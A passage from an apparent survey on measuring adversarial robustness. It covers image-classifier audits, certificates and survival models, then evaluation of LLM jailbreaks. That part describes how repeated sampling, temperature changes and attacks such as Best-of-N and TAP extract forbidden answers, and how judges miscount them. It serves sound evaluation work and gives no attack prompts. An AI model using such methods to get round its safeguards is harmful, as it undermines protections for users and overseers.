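Averages also hide which inputs are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, try to expose a defence's weakest points by planting examples in its training data. They borrow the idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, to see how much a model reveals about them. The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and adversarial training at 8/255:

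1. Train a reference model on the original 50,000 images. For each image it classifies correctly, note the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score.
2. Estimate how small an attacker could make the correct class's lead over the runner-up. If the lead is m and its gradient is ∇m, the estimate is m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where ‖∇m‖₁ adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries. Choose the 500 images (1%) with the lowest values.
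3. Change the labels of these images to the runner-up class. Leave the images themselves unaltered and keep no correctly labelled copies.
4. Train the defended model on the altered data set.
5. Check which canaries the model now gives the false label. It did so for 67.40%, or 337 of 500.
6. For each of these, run 20 steps of PGD towards the true label, within 8/255.

The last step restored the true label for 91.10% of the 337 canaries, and 61.13% needed a perturbation of no more than 4/255. An ordinary attack on the same model at the same budget succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the model classified correctly. Two other training methods, MART and TRADES, showed the same kind of gap, with recovery rates of 88.59% and 64.29% and ordinary attack success rates of 35.49% and 38.65%, respectively.

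Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses. The measurements look reliable, since three training runs with different random seeds gave recovery rates between 88.45% and 91.10%, but they could be reliable without supporting this conclusion.

#### Turning a wrong answer into a right one

The two rates measure different tasks, because an ordinary attack tries to make a correct answer wrong, while the audit tries to make a wrong answer right. A relabelled cat image still looks like a cat, and the training data contain thousands of other cats with the correct label. The model has probably learned the false label only for a small region around that one image, so a small step in almost any cat-like direction leads back to "cat". Easy recovery may therefore be a sign that the model has learned the class well, and an attacker gains nothing from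 it.

Jung and Szyller's additional experiments mostly support this reading. In one, they matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and similar estimated lead, which they did not relabel. The model still gave 119 of these 500 images the runner-up label. PGD restored the true label for 118 of the 119, with smaller changes on average than the canaries needed (2.82/255 compared with 3.87/255). Jung and Szyller take this as evidence that naturally vulnerable examples already exist. But the model misclassified these images before any attack, so in a test set they would already count as errors in robust accuracy.

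Choosing the most vulnerable images also mattered less than one might expect. When Jung and Szyller picked both the canaries and their false labels at random, the recovery rate was still 80%, although the model had learned only 15 of the 500 false labels.

In another experiment, Jung and Szyller added ImageNet pictures to the training data of CIFAR-10 models, giving some a false label and others the correct one. When a model had learned the false label, attacks changed its prediction to the true class for 38% to 72% of the pictures, depending on the set-up. When it had learned the correct label, attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded for only 8% to 29%. The two groups contained different pictures, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the ranges don't overlap.

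A further experiment varied the number of copies of each canary in the training data. With one copy, the model learned 25.0% of the false labels, and the attack reversed 65.60% of those. With ten copies, it learned 60.2%, and the attack reversed only 35.88% of those. Recovery therefore depends partly on how firmly training has fixed the false label. This offers another explanation for the low recovery rate of TRADES, which learned 98% of its false labels, compared with 67.40% for ordinary adversarial training. TRADES may fit individual labels more closely, in which case its lower recovery rate doesn't show that it is more robust.

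Jung and Szyller also raised the recovery rate for TRADES from 64.29% to 73.81% by twice moving the canaries closer to the decision boundary and retraining. This increase is partly a result of the method itself, because a canary closer to the boundary is easier to push across it. For two certified defences, no recovery succeeded within the distance that a proof covered.

Their starting point is still sound, because an average success rate can hide a very vulnerable minority. If attacks succeeded on every image in a group making up 1% of the data, that group would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. A fairer test would select images with the same formula, leave their labels unchanged, and attack the ones that the model classifies correctly. The result could be validly compared with 36.82%, since both attacks would turn right answers into wrong ones.

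An evaluator can also find the most vulnerable inputs of a finished model. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every test image, and sorting the images by distance puts the easiest targets first. If most of the easiest targets are cats that the model misclassifies as dogs, for example, the developer knows where to add training data. The canary audit can't be run on a finished model because the canaries have to be in the training data, so it tests a different model from the one the developer would deploy.

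## Making claims about attacks that have not been run

The measurements in the previous sections all come from attacks that someone has run. A claim about other attacks needs either a proof or an extrapolation. A proof shows that no change within a stated limit can cause an error, whatever method an attacker uses. Extrapolating means fitting a statistical model to the results of past attacks and assuming that future attacks will follow the same pattern.

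### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of proof method. Exact methods determine whether an image has an adversarial example, but in 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that an image has no adversarial example or are inconclusive, and they are sometimes inconclusive for images that have none.

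Interval bound propagation is a conservative method that tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose a and b can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, and one unit computes a − b while another computes b − a. Each result can vary by 0.2 in either direction, so the method calculates that their sum can vary by 0.4, although the sum is always zero. Such overestimates accumulate over many layers, and the method may then fail to certify an image even though no allowed perturbation changes the network's prediction.

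Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both for the same networks, using AutoAttack for the upper bound. Reporting both can also expose mistakes, because accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy only if the proof or the attack contains an error.

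### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method works with a network of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It turns an ordinary network, the base classifier, into a "smoothed" classifier that decides by majority vote:

1. Train the base classifier on images with added random noise. The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. To classify an image, make many noisy copies, let the base classifier label each one, and return the most common label.
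3. To certify the image, use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. Then label 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that class.
4. From the count, compute a value p that the true probability of the top class exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

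The proof rests on how much the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. If an attacker changes the image by an ℓ2 distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d, and the top class can lose only a limited share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a base classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change. The top class then still has a probability of

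Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, this is 91% at d = 0.25, 63% at d = 0.5 and 50% at about d = 0.58, where the majority may be lost.

The formula assumes that a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. A more general version replaces Φ⁻¹(p) with ½[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)], where p is the top class's probability and q is the runner-up's. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an image even if the top class has less than half the votes. For example, if p = 0.45, q = 0.20 and σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.09.

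On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 permits a change of 255 steps to one pixel or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. Adding more noise to the images allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The classifier used for the 49% result at 0.5 had a standard accuracy of 67%, and the one used for the 12% result at 3.0 had a standard accuracy of 44%.

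A certificate from sampling can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.1%, which could mean about ten false certificates on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, p is only about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy at larger radii is therefore zero, however robust the classifier is.

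### How far apart the two bounds are

The MNIST classifier mentioned earlier had bounds only 0.64 points apart, but most published gaps are wider and some are hard to interpret. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports 70% certified accuracy and 100% "empirical robustness" on the HIKARI data set, a gap of 30 points. The 100% is a percentage of the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the 70% is a percentage of all inputs. If the model's clean accuracy were 85%, its accuracy under attack would also be 85% and the true gap would be 15 points.

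A weak attack and weak certificates may also have widened this gap. The paper used only a transfer attack, and a direct one might have found errors. The certificates used only 200 noisy copies per input. At Cohen and colleagues' confidence level, 200 unanimous votes would certify a radius of at most 1.8σ, less than half the maximum possible with 100,000 votes.

For photographs, the lower bound from certificates and the upper bound from attacks often use different distances. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) calls certificates pessimistic by design because, at small budgets, its model's accuracy under attack is well above its certified accuracy. But the certificates cover ℓ2 changes and the attacks use ℓ∞ changes, so the two figures aren't bounds on the same quantity.

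An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, a certificate with a radius above 1.74 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, the reference budget. The best smoothed classifier compared in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) had a certified accuracy of 23.1% at a radius of 1.75. The top model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 50-point difference is between one model's proven accuracy and a different model's accuracy against the attacks that were run.

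On ImageNet, such proofs do not cover the reference budget, an ℓ∞ change of 4/255. A change within that budget to a 224-by-224-pixel image can have an ℓ2 size of 6.1, while smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies certifies an ℓ2 size of at most 3.8. The robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have accuracies of 26% to 64% under AutoAttack at this budget, but ordinary smoothing would give a lower bound of zero on accuracy.

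### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate gives no information about changes beyond its radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone can't guarantee the answer outside the ℓ2 ball, because for every larger change there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed version gives a different answer. Shifting a photograph by one pixel usually moves it far outside the ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes research that uses other noise distributions to certify regions of different shapes, but an evaluator still has to choose the shape in advance.

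#### Spoofed certificates

An image can also receive a wrong label and a valid certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced such images with the Shadow Attack. The attack penalises changes that are not smooth, that shift the image's average colour or that affect red, green and blue differently, but it sets no fixed limit on their ℓp size. The result can resemble a faint shadow, which looks natural but is large in ℓ2 distance.

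To get a certificate as well as a wrong label, the attack maximises the average score of a wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image. Against smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, the altered images had larger average radii than natural ones at all four noise levels:

| Data set | σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
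| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On ImageNet, the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes.

The certificates remain correct. If an altered image has a certified radius of 0.35, every image within that distance gets the same wrong label, so the original, if classified correctly, must be further away. Certified accuracy is also unaffected, because evaluators compute it on unaltered test images with known labels. But the certificates can mislead someone who receives an image of unknown origin and takes a large radius as evidence that its label is right.

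Certificates can even help an attacker, since a certified radius shows how far an input has to move before its label can change. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this radius to guide its search. It found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

### Average certified radius

Researchers often summarise smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius (ACR), which counts the radius of a misclassified image as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius and, like the area under a robustness curve, may not show at which radii a classifier is robust. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted a model for smoothing and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on ACR alone and did not have higher certified accuracy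 at every radius.

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the evaluator uses enough noisy copies. They illustrate this with two equally common classes and σ = 1. The constant classifier is right on half the images, always with unanimous votes. Another classifier is right on every image, with 90% of the votes. Their ACRs depend on the number of noisy copies:

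| Copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. With 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹, which rises steeply near 1. With σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising it from zero to 76%. Training for a high ACR therefore favours images that are already easy. To demonstrate this, Sun and colleagues dropped hard images from training, showed the network easy ones more often and trained it on noise chosen to cause errors. This gave the highest ACR of any method they compared on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, the certified accuracies in per cent were:

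| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real, but the second classifier's accuracy at radius zero is 9 points lower. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of vote shares over all test images. A model that has at least as many images above every vote share from 50% to 100% is better, however many copies the evaluator uses.

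### Overlap between classes

Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that certified accuracy on some data sets is low partly because the classes overlap. A blurred photograph might show a cat or the back of a dog, so even the best possible classifier sometimes mislabels such images. Its error rate, the lowest achievable, is called the Bayes error. A robust classifier must also keep its label the same under every permitted change to an image, so it fails on additional images near the overlap.

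One way to calculate a limit on certified accuracy is to estimate how the images of each class are distributed, spread each distribution out by the perturbation budget, and add up the share of images near the resulting boundaries. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, this method gives a maximum of 67.49%. The best published certified accuracy cited for comparison rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so by this estimate little room for improvement would remain.

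The CIFAR-10 limit is probably too low. It is meant to apply to every classifier, whether or not its robustness can be certified, yet the top RobustBench model's accuracy under AutoAttack exceeds it at four times the perturbation budget. The limit can be right only if AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 78.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. If those certificates hold for every such change to the pixels, the limit is wrong.

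Zhang and Sun's formula can give too low a limit even when the distributions are known exactly. Suppose one class is spread evenly from −2.2 to −1.2 on a line, the other from 1.2 to 2.2, and the budget is 1. A boundary at zero gives perfect robust accuracy, because no permitted change can move a point across it. But the formula gives a maximum of 91%, because it first spreads the classes towards each other by the budget and then subtracts everything within about the same distance of the new boundary.

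The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on estimating a distribution over 3,072 colour values from tens of thousands of images, which is very hard to do accurately. Zhang and Sun defend the idea that classes overlap by noting that people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But they estimate the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at only 3.1% to 5.2%, so doubtful labels alone explain little of the 32.5% error that the limit implies. The general argument still holds, because the classes do overlap somewhat and no proof method can certify a correct answer where the correct answer is uncertain.

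### Survival models of failure under attack

Proofs of robustness hold for every attack within a limit, but for large models and realistic changes they often guarantee little. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) instead try to predict failure from past results. They use survival analysis, a method for studying how long patients live in medicine or how long parts last in engineering. Here, survival time is the computing time an attack needs to make a classifier fail.

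The survival function S(t) is the probability that the classifier has not failed by time t. In an accelerated failure time model,

S(t) = S₀(t / φ), with φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ).

S₀ is a baseline curve, the x values describe the test conditions, and the θ values are coefficients fitted to the data. Each condition stretches or shrinks the time axis by a fixed factor. A defence with a factor of 1.5, for example, might raise the time by which half the attacks succeed from 2 to 3 seconds, and the time by which 90% succeed from 10 to 15. For the baseline, Meyers and colleagues prefer a Weibull curve, exp(−(λt)ᵏ), where λ sets the speed of failure and k determines whether the risk rises or falls over time.

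Their data come from tens of thousands of experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked networks of five depths, undefended or with one of four simple defences, such as adding noise or reducing numerical precision. The six attacks included a one-step gradient attack, PGD and an attack that uses only the model's final labels. The conditions in the model included the attack and its strength, the defence, the number of layers, and the time the network takes to train and to make one prediction.

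#### How well the model fits

Meyers and colleagues fitted the models to 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. On CIFAR-10, the Weibull model had a concordance of 0.92 on both parts. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two cases fails first, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The Weibull model's predicted failure probabilities differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.02 on both parts. The choice of curve mattered, since a simpler exponential model had an average error of 0.04 on the fitted data and 0.19 on the test data.

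The model fits new combinations of familiar conditions well. But Meyers and colleagues report no test that left out an entire attack, defence or data set, so the results don't show how well the model would predict the results of an attack absent from its training data.

The high concordance may also partly reflect how predictable computing time is. Meyers and colleagues timed each batch of images and divided by the number of images, so every image in a batch got the same time, whether the attack succeeded on it immediately or not at all. They also limited the iterative attacks to ten iterations, so much of the measured time depends on which attack runs and how fast the network is. For example, deeper networks had longer survival times mainly because they take longer to make a prediction. Running a classifier on a slower computer would make it more robust by this measure without removing any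 adversarial examples.

### Predicting a new kind of attack

A fitted model has coefficients only for the attacks in its data. Predicting survival under a new attack would require deriving its effect from properties known in advance, such as its budget and query count. The new attack would also have to act as the model assumes. *A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model* (2020), which concerns survival analysis in general, says that such models fit best when each condition multiplies survival time. A new attack could then make defences fail ten times as fast as PGD does, but that factor would have to be the same for every defence unless the model included terms for particular combinations of attack and defence.

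Earlier re-tests contradict this assumption. Against the Pang classifier in Croce and Hein's study, APGD nearly always failed with cross-entropy but always succeeded with the DLR loss. With cross-entropy, the attack had stopped making progress, so no factor fitted to its running times could have predicted the DLR result. For an ordinary adversarially trained model, the two losses gave similar accuracies, so one factor per attack could not describe both classifiers.

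A better test would fit the model to five of the six attacks, predict the sixth, and repeat this for each attack in turn. A stricter one would fit it to attacks published before a certain date and predict later ones. In either case, the number of attack types matters more than the number of experiments, because thousands of PGD runs provide little evidence about an attack that works differently. Even if all six predictions succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, assuming future attacks were drawn at random from the same population.

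Future attacks, however, are not such a random sample, because an attacker chooses a method after studying the defence. In a medical trial, by contrast, researchers can expect future patients to resemble past ones because nobody selects them to make the treatment fail. Designers also usually publish a defence only once it withstands the attacks they know, so it will tend to do better against those attacks than against new ones. The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all done well in their designers' own tests.

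Old attacks remain available, so evidence that a classifier fails is more likely to hold for future attackers than evidence that it survives. If PGD breaks a classifier within seconds, a future attacker with the same access can break it at least as fast. This supports using the survival metric to reject vulnerable designs early, which is one of the purposes Meyers (2025) gives for it in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A long predicted survival time is much weaker evidence, because new attacks can only shorten it.

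## Success rates for language models, where the budget is the number of attempts

Meyers and colleagues measured how long a classifier withstood attack, in computing time, instead of measuring the size of the change to its input. Researchers who test large language models also replace the size of the change with another measure, because ε has no natural counterpart there. They start with a list of forbidden requests, such as a request for help building a phishing website. They then use attacks called jailbreaks to try to make the model comply with each request, and a judge decides whether the model's answer counts as a success.

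Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* why limiting the input makes little sense for language models. Limits on changes to an image are meant to keep its true label the same, but a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the user typed. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything.

They limit the attacker's effort instead, in one of three units:

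- Attempts are the answers that the attacker may collect for each request.
- Calls to the target model also include any answers that the attack uses for preparation.
- Computation is the number of arithmetic operations that the attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the success rate against this number and reports how much computation it takes to reach 50%, much like the median minimum distance for images.

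With a budget of K attempts, the success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a request only if all K attempts succeed. If an attack works half the time on a request, the chance that the request counts as a success after ten attempts is 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under the stricter one. The usual rule suits an attacker who needs only one forbidden answer, while the stricter rule measures how reliably an attack works.

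### Equal rates on the first attempt

If every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Suppose two models each give a forbidden answer on 1% of single attempts. With model A, every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, while with model B, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker has obtained a forbidden answer to about 63% of requests on model A but still 1% on model B.

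An evaluator can't distinguish these models by their success rate at one attempt. The rate at 100 attempts isn't enough either, because the 63% could also come from a model that always complies with 63% of the requests and never with the others. The evaluator can distinguish them by recording the successes for each request. In 100 attempts on each of 1,000 requests, A and B would each produce about 1,000 successes, but A's would be spread over about 630 requests and B's would all come from the same ten.

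Real models tend to fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a few requests have tiny success probabilities and are likely to keep failing after many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no such group to slow the average's decline.

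### Predicting the rate at a larger budget

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict success rates at budgets too expensive to test. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The success rate at a large number of attempts N is then approximately

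1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. The smaller α is, the more requests have probabilities near zero and the more slowly the rate rises.

A third model, C, illustrates this. Its average success probability is also 1%, but the probabilities follow a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so about half the requests have a probability below 1 in 10,000:

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
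|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1% | 37% |

To predict the rate at N attempts from a test with n, Feng and colleagues estimate α from the number of successes for each request and then calculate

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

For model C, the 22% at 100 attempts gives a prediction of 38% at 1,000, close to the true 37%.

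They tested the method on three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats the observed share of successes for each request as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points. It gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding, so it tends to predict too low a rate. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.62%; the simpler method predicted 77.23% and the new one 89.44%.

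This prediction is much narrower than the ones survival models would need to make about new attacks, because the attack, model, judge and type of request all stay the same and only the number of attempts grows. The beta distribution also assumes that even the hardest requests have some chance of succeeding. Since α is above zero, the formula approaches 100% for every model, even one that would refuse some requests forever. A test with 100 attempts can't show whether a request's probability of success on each attempt is zero or 1 in 100,000.

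### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set two conditions in *Comparison requires valid measurement* for concluding from success rates that one model is safer than another or one attack more effective. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately.

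They illustrate the first problem with a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers collected 392 answers per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they collected a single answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

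#### The repeated-sampling experiment

The attack with the 89% success rate varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the varied settings or the extra attempts explained its success. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests under 49 settings and collected 49 answers to each request under every setting.

The success rate for a single answer was about 20% at nearly all sampling settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where word choice is most random. The rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose clearly as the settings became more random. More random settings lowered the success probability for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero.

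Suppose two requests have success probabilities of 40% and 0% per attempt, and a new setting changes them to 35% and 5%. The average success rate for one attempt is 20% in both settings. With 49 attempts, the average chance of at least one success is 50% in the original setting, because the second request never succeeds. In the new setting it is 96%, because the second request now has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

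Repetition alone can raise the success rate, so an attack with many attempts needs a baseline with equally many. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues, using the same requests and a similar number of attempts, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks and less than 60% for most of the others. Its baseline of 31% came from one attempt per request. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over the baseline came from the number of attempts.

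The same requests also raise a problem of measurement validity, because answering them is not always harmful. One, for example, asks how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests in the category of political activities, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

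### Eleven attacks with equal numbers of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-tested 11 published attacks with the same maximum number of calls to the target model. They give three reasons for counting calls:

- Every attack that works only through a model's inputs and outputs has to call the model, whereas only some attacks use a second language model to write prompts.
- Companies limit how often users may call their models and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests.
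- Anyone can count calls, but outsiders can't measure how much computation a company's model uses.

Every answer from the target model counts as a call, including refusals and answers the attack collects in preparation. The attack on each request stops when it succeeds or reaches the call limit. He and colleagues define ASR@B as the share of requests broken within B calls and plot it for every budget up to 100, which gives the counterpart of a robustness curve.

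As with robustness curves, the lines can cross. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared TAP, an attack that uses a second language model, with Best-of-N, a simpler attack that keeps sampling variants of the request:

| Calls per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP's early lead is large, but Best-of-N's later lead is nine of 200 requests, or 4.5 points. If the two attacks had been tested on separate samples of 200 requests, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±4.7 points, slightly larger than the lead itself. The data therefore show clearly that TAP loses its advantage, but they are weaker evidence that Best-of-N overtakes it. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where Best-of-N began behind another attack and had passed it by 15 attempts.

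The ranking also depended on the model. Averaged over five models at 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of requests, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that use a second language model. On GPT-4o alone, its rate was 54.5%, lower than five of the seven. An attack's complexity does not reliably indicate its strength, but Best-of-N's high average does not make it a good test for every model.

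Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in how much other work they require. The most successful attack, ReNeLLM, had an average success rate of 98.7% and needed 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it called a second model many times before contacting the target. No attack that used a second model was efficient in its calls to both models. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their budget also ignores the length of the prompts, the price of using the model and the human work of writing prompts in advance. They also left out attacks that take place over a conversation.

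The results of He and colleagues also can't show how much each attack gains over the baseline of repeating the request, because all target models ran at temperature 0. At that setting, a model mostly gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt.

### Errors by the judge

Checking an attack on an image classifier means comparing two labels, but checking one on a language model means judging whether a free-form answer really provides forbidden help. People are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of answers, so most researchers use an automated judge. The simplest kind searches for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. Other judges are language models given written instructions, or classifiers trained on labelled answers.

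Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much success rates can differ between judges. One of their eight attacks had the highest success rate under a keyword judge (96.0%) and the lowest under a language-model judge (2.7%). They reviewed 50 of one model's answers to this attack, and 31 only restated the request.

Success rates also varied by judge when requests were repeated without changes. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% according to every judge. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% according to the keyword judge, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Repetition uncovered real failures that the single-answer test missed, but more than half of the successes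 counted by the keyword judge were probably spurious.

#### How errors change the rate

For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that an evaluator should expect to measure:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the first model, its measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on its answers.

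An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (t − f), which is 50% for both models here. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, rather than only its overall accuracy.

Over many attempts, a judge's small errors add up. Suppose a model never gives a forbidden answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time. After 100 attempts, 63% of requests have at least one flagged answer, the same rate as for model A. The two models would have the same budget curve, so only checking the flagged answers could tell them apart.

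#### Two audits from March 2026

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and had people label the answers that a judge called StrongREJECT had classed as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful. Four other judges then rated a balanced selection of 2,746 of the answers, with accuracy close to chance.

The selection makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary answers, because it leaves out clear refusals that any judge would recognise. But it suits repeated sampling, where one flagged answer out of thousands is enough to count a request as broken. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this audit. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the audit multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. That correction may go too far if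 a request has several flagged answers, since only one of them needs to be a real success. The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

This also affects the crossing between TAP and Best-of-N. He and colleagues used an automated judge and stopped at the first success, so Best-of-N's additional calls gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. Some of its gain between 5 and 100 calls may be false positives.

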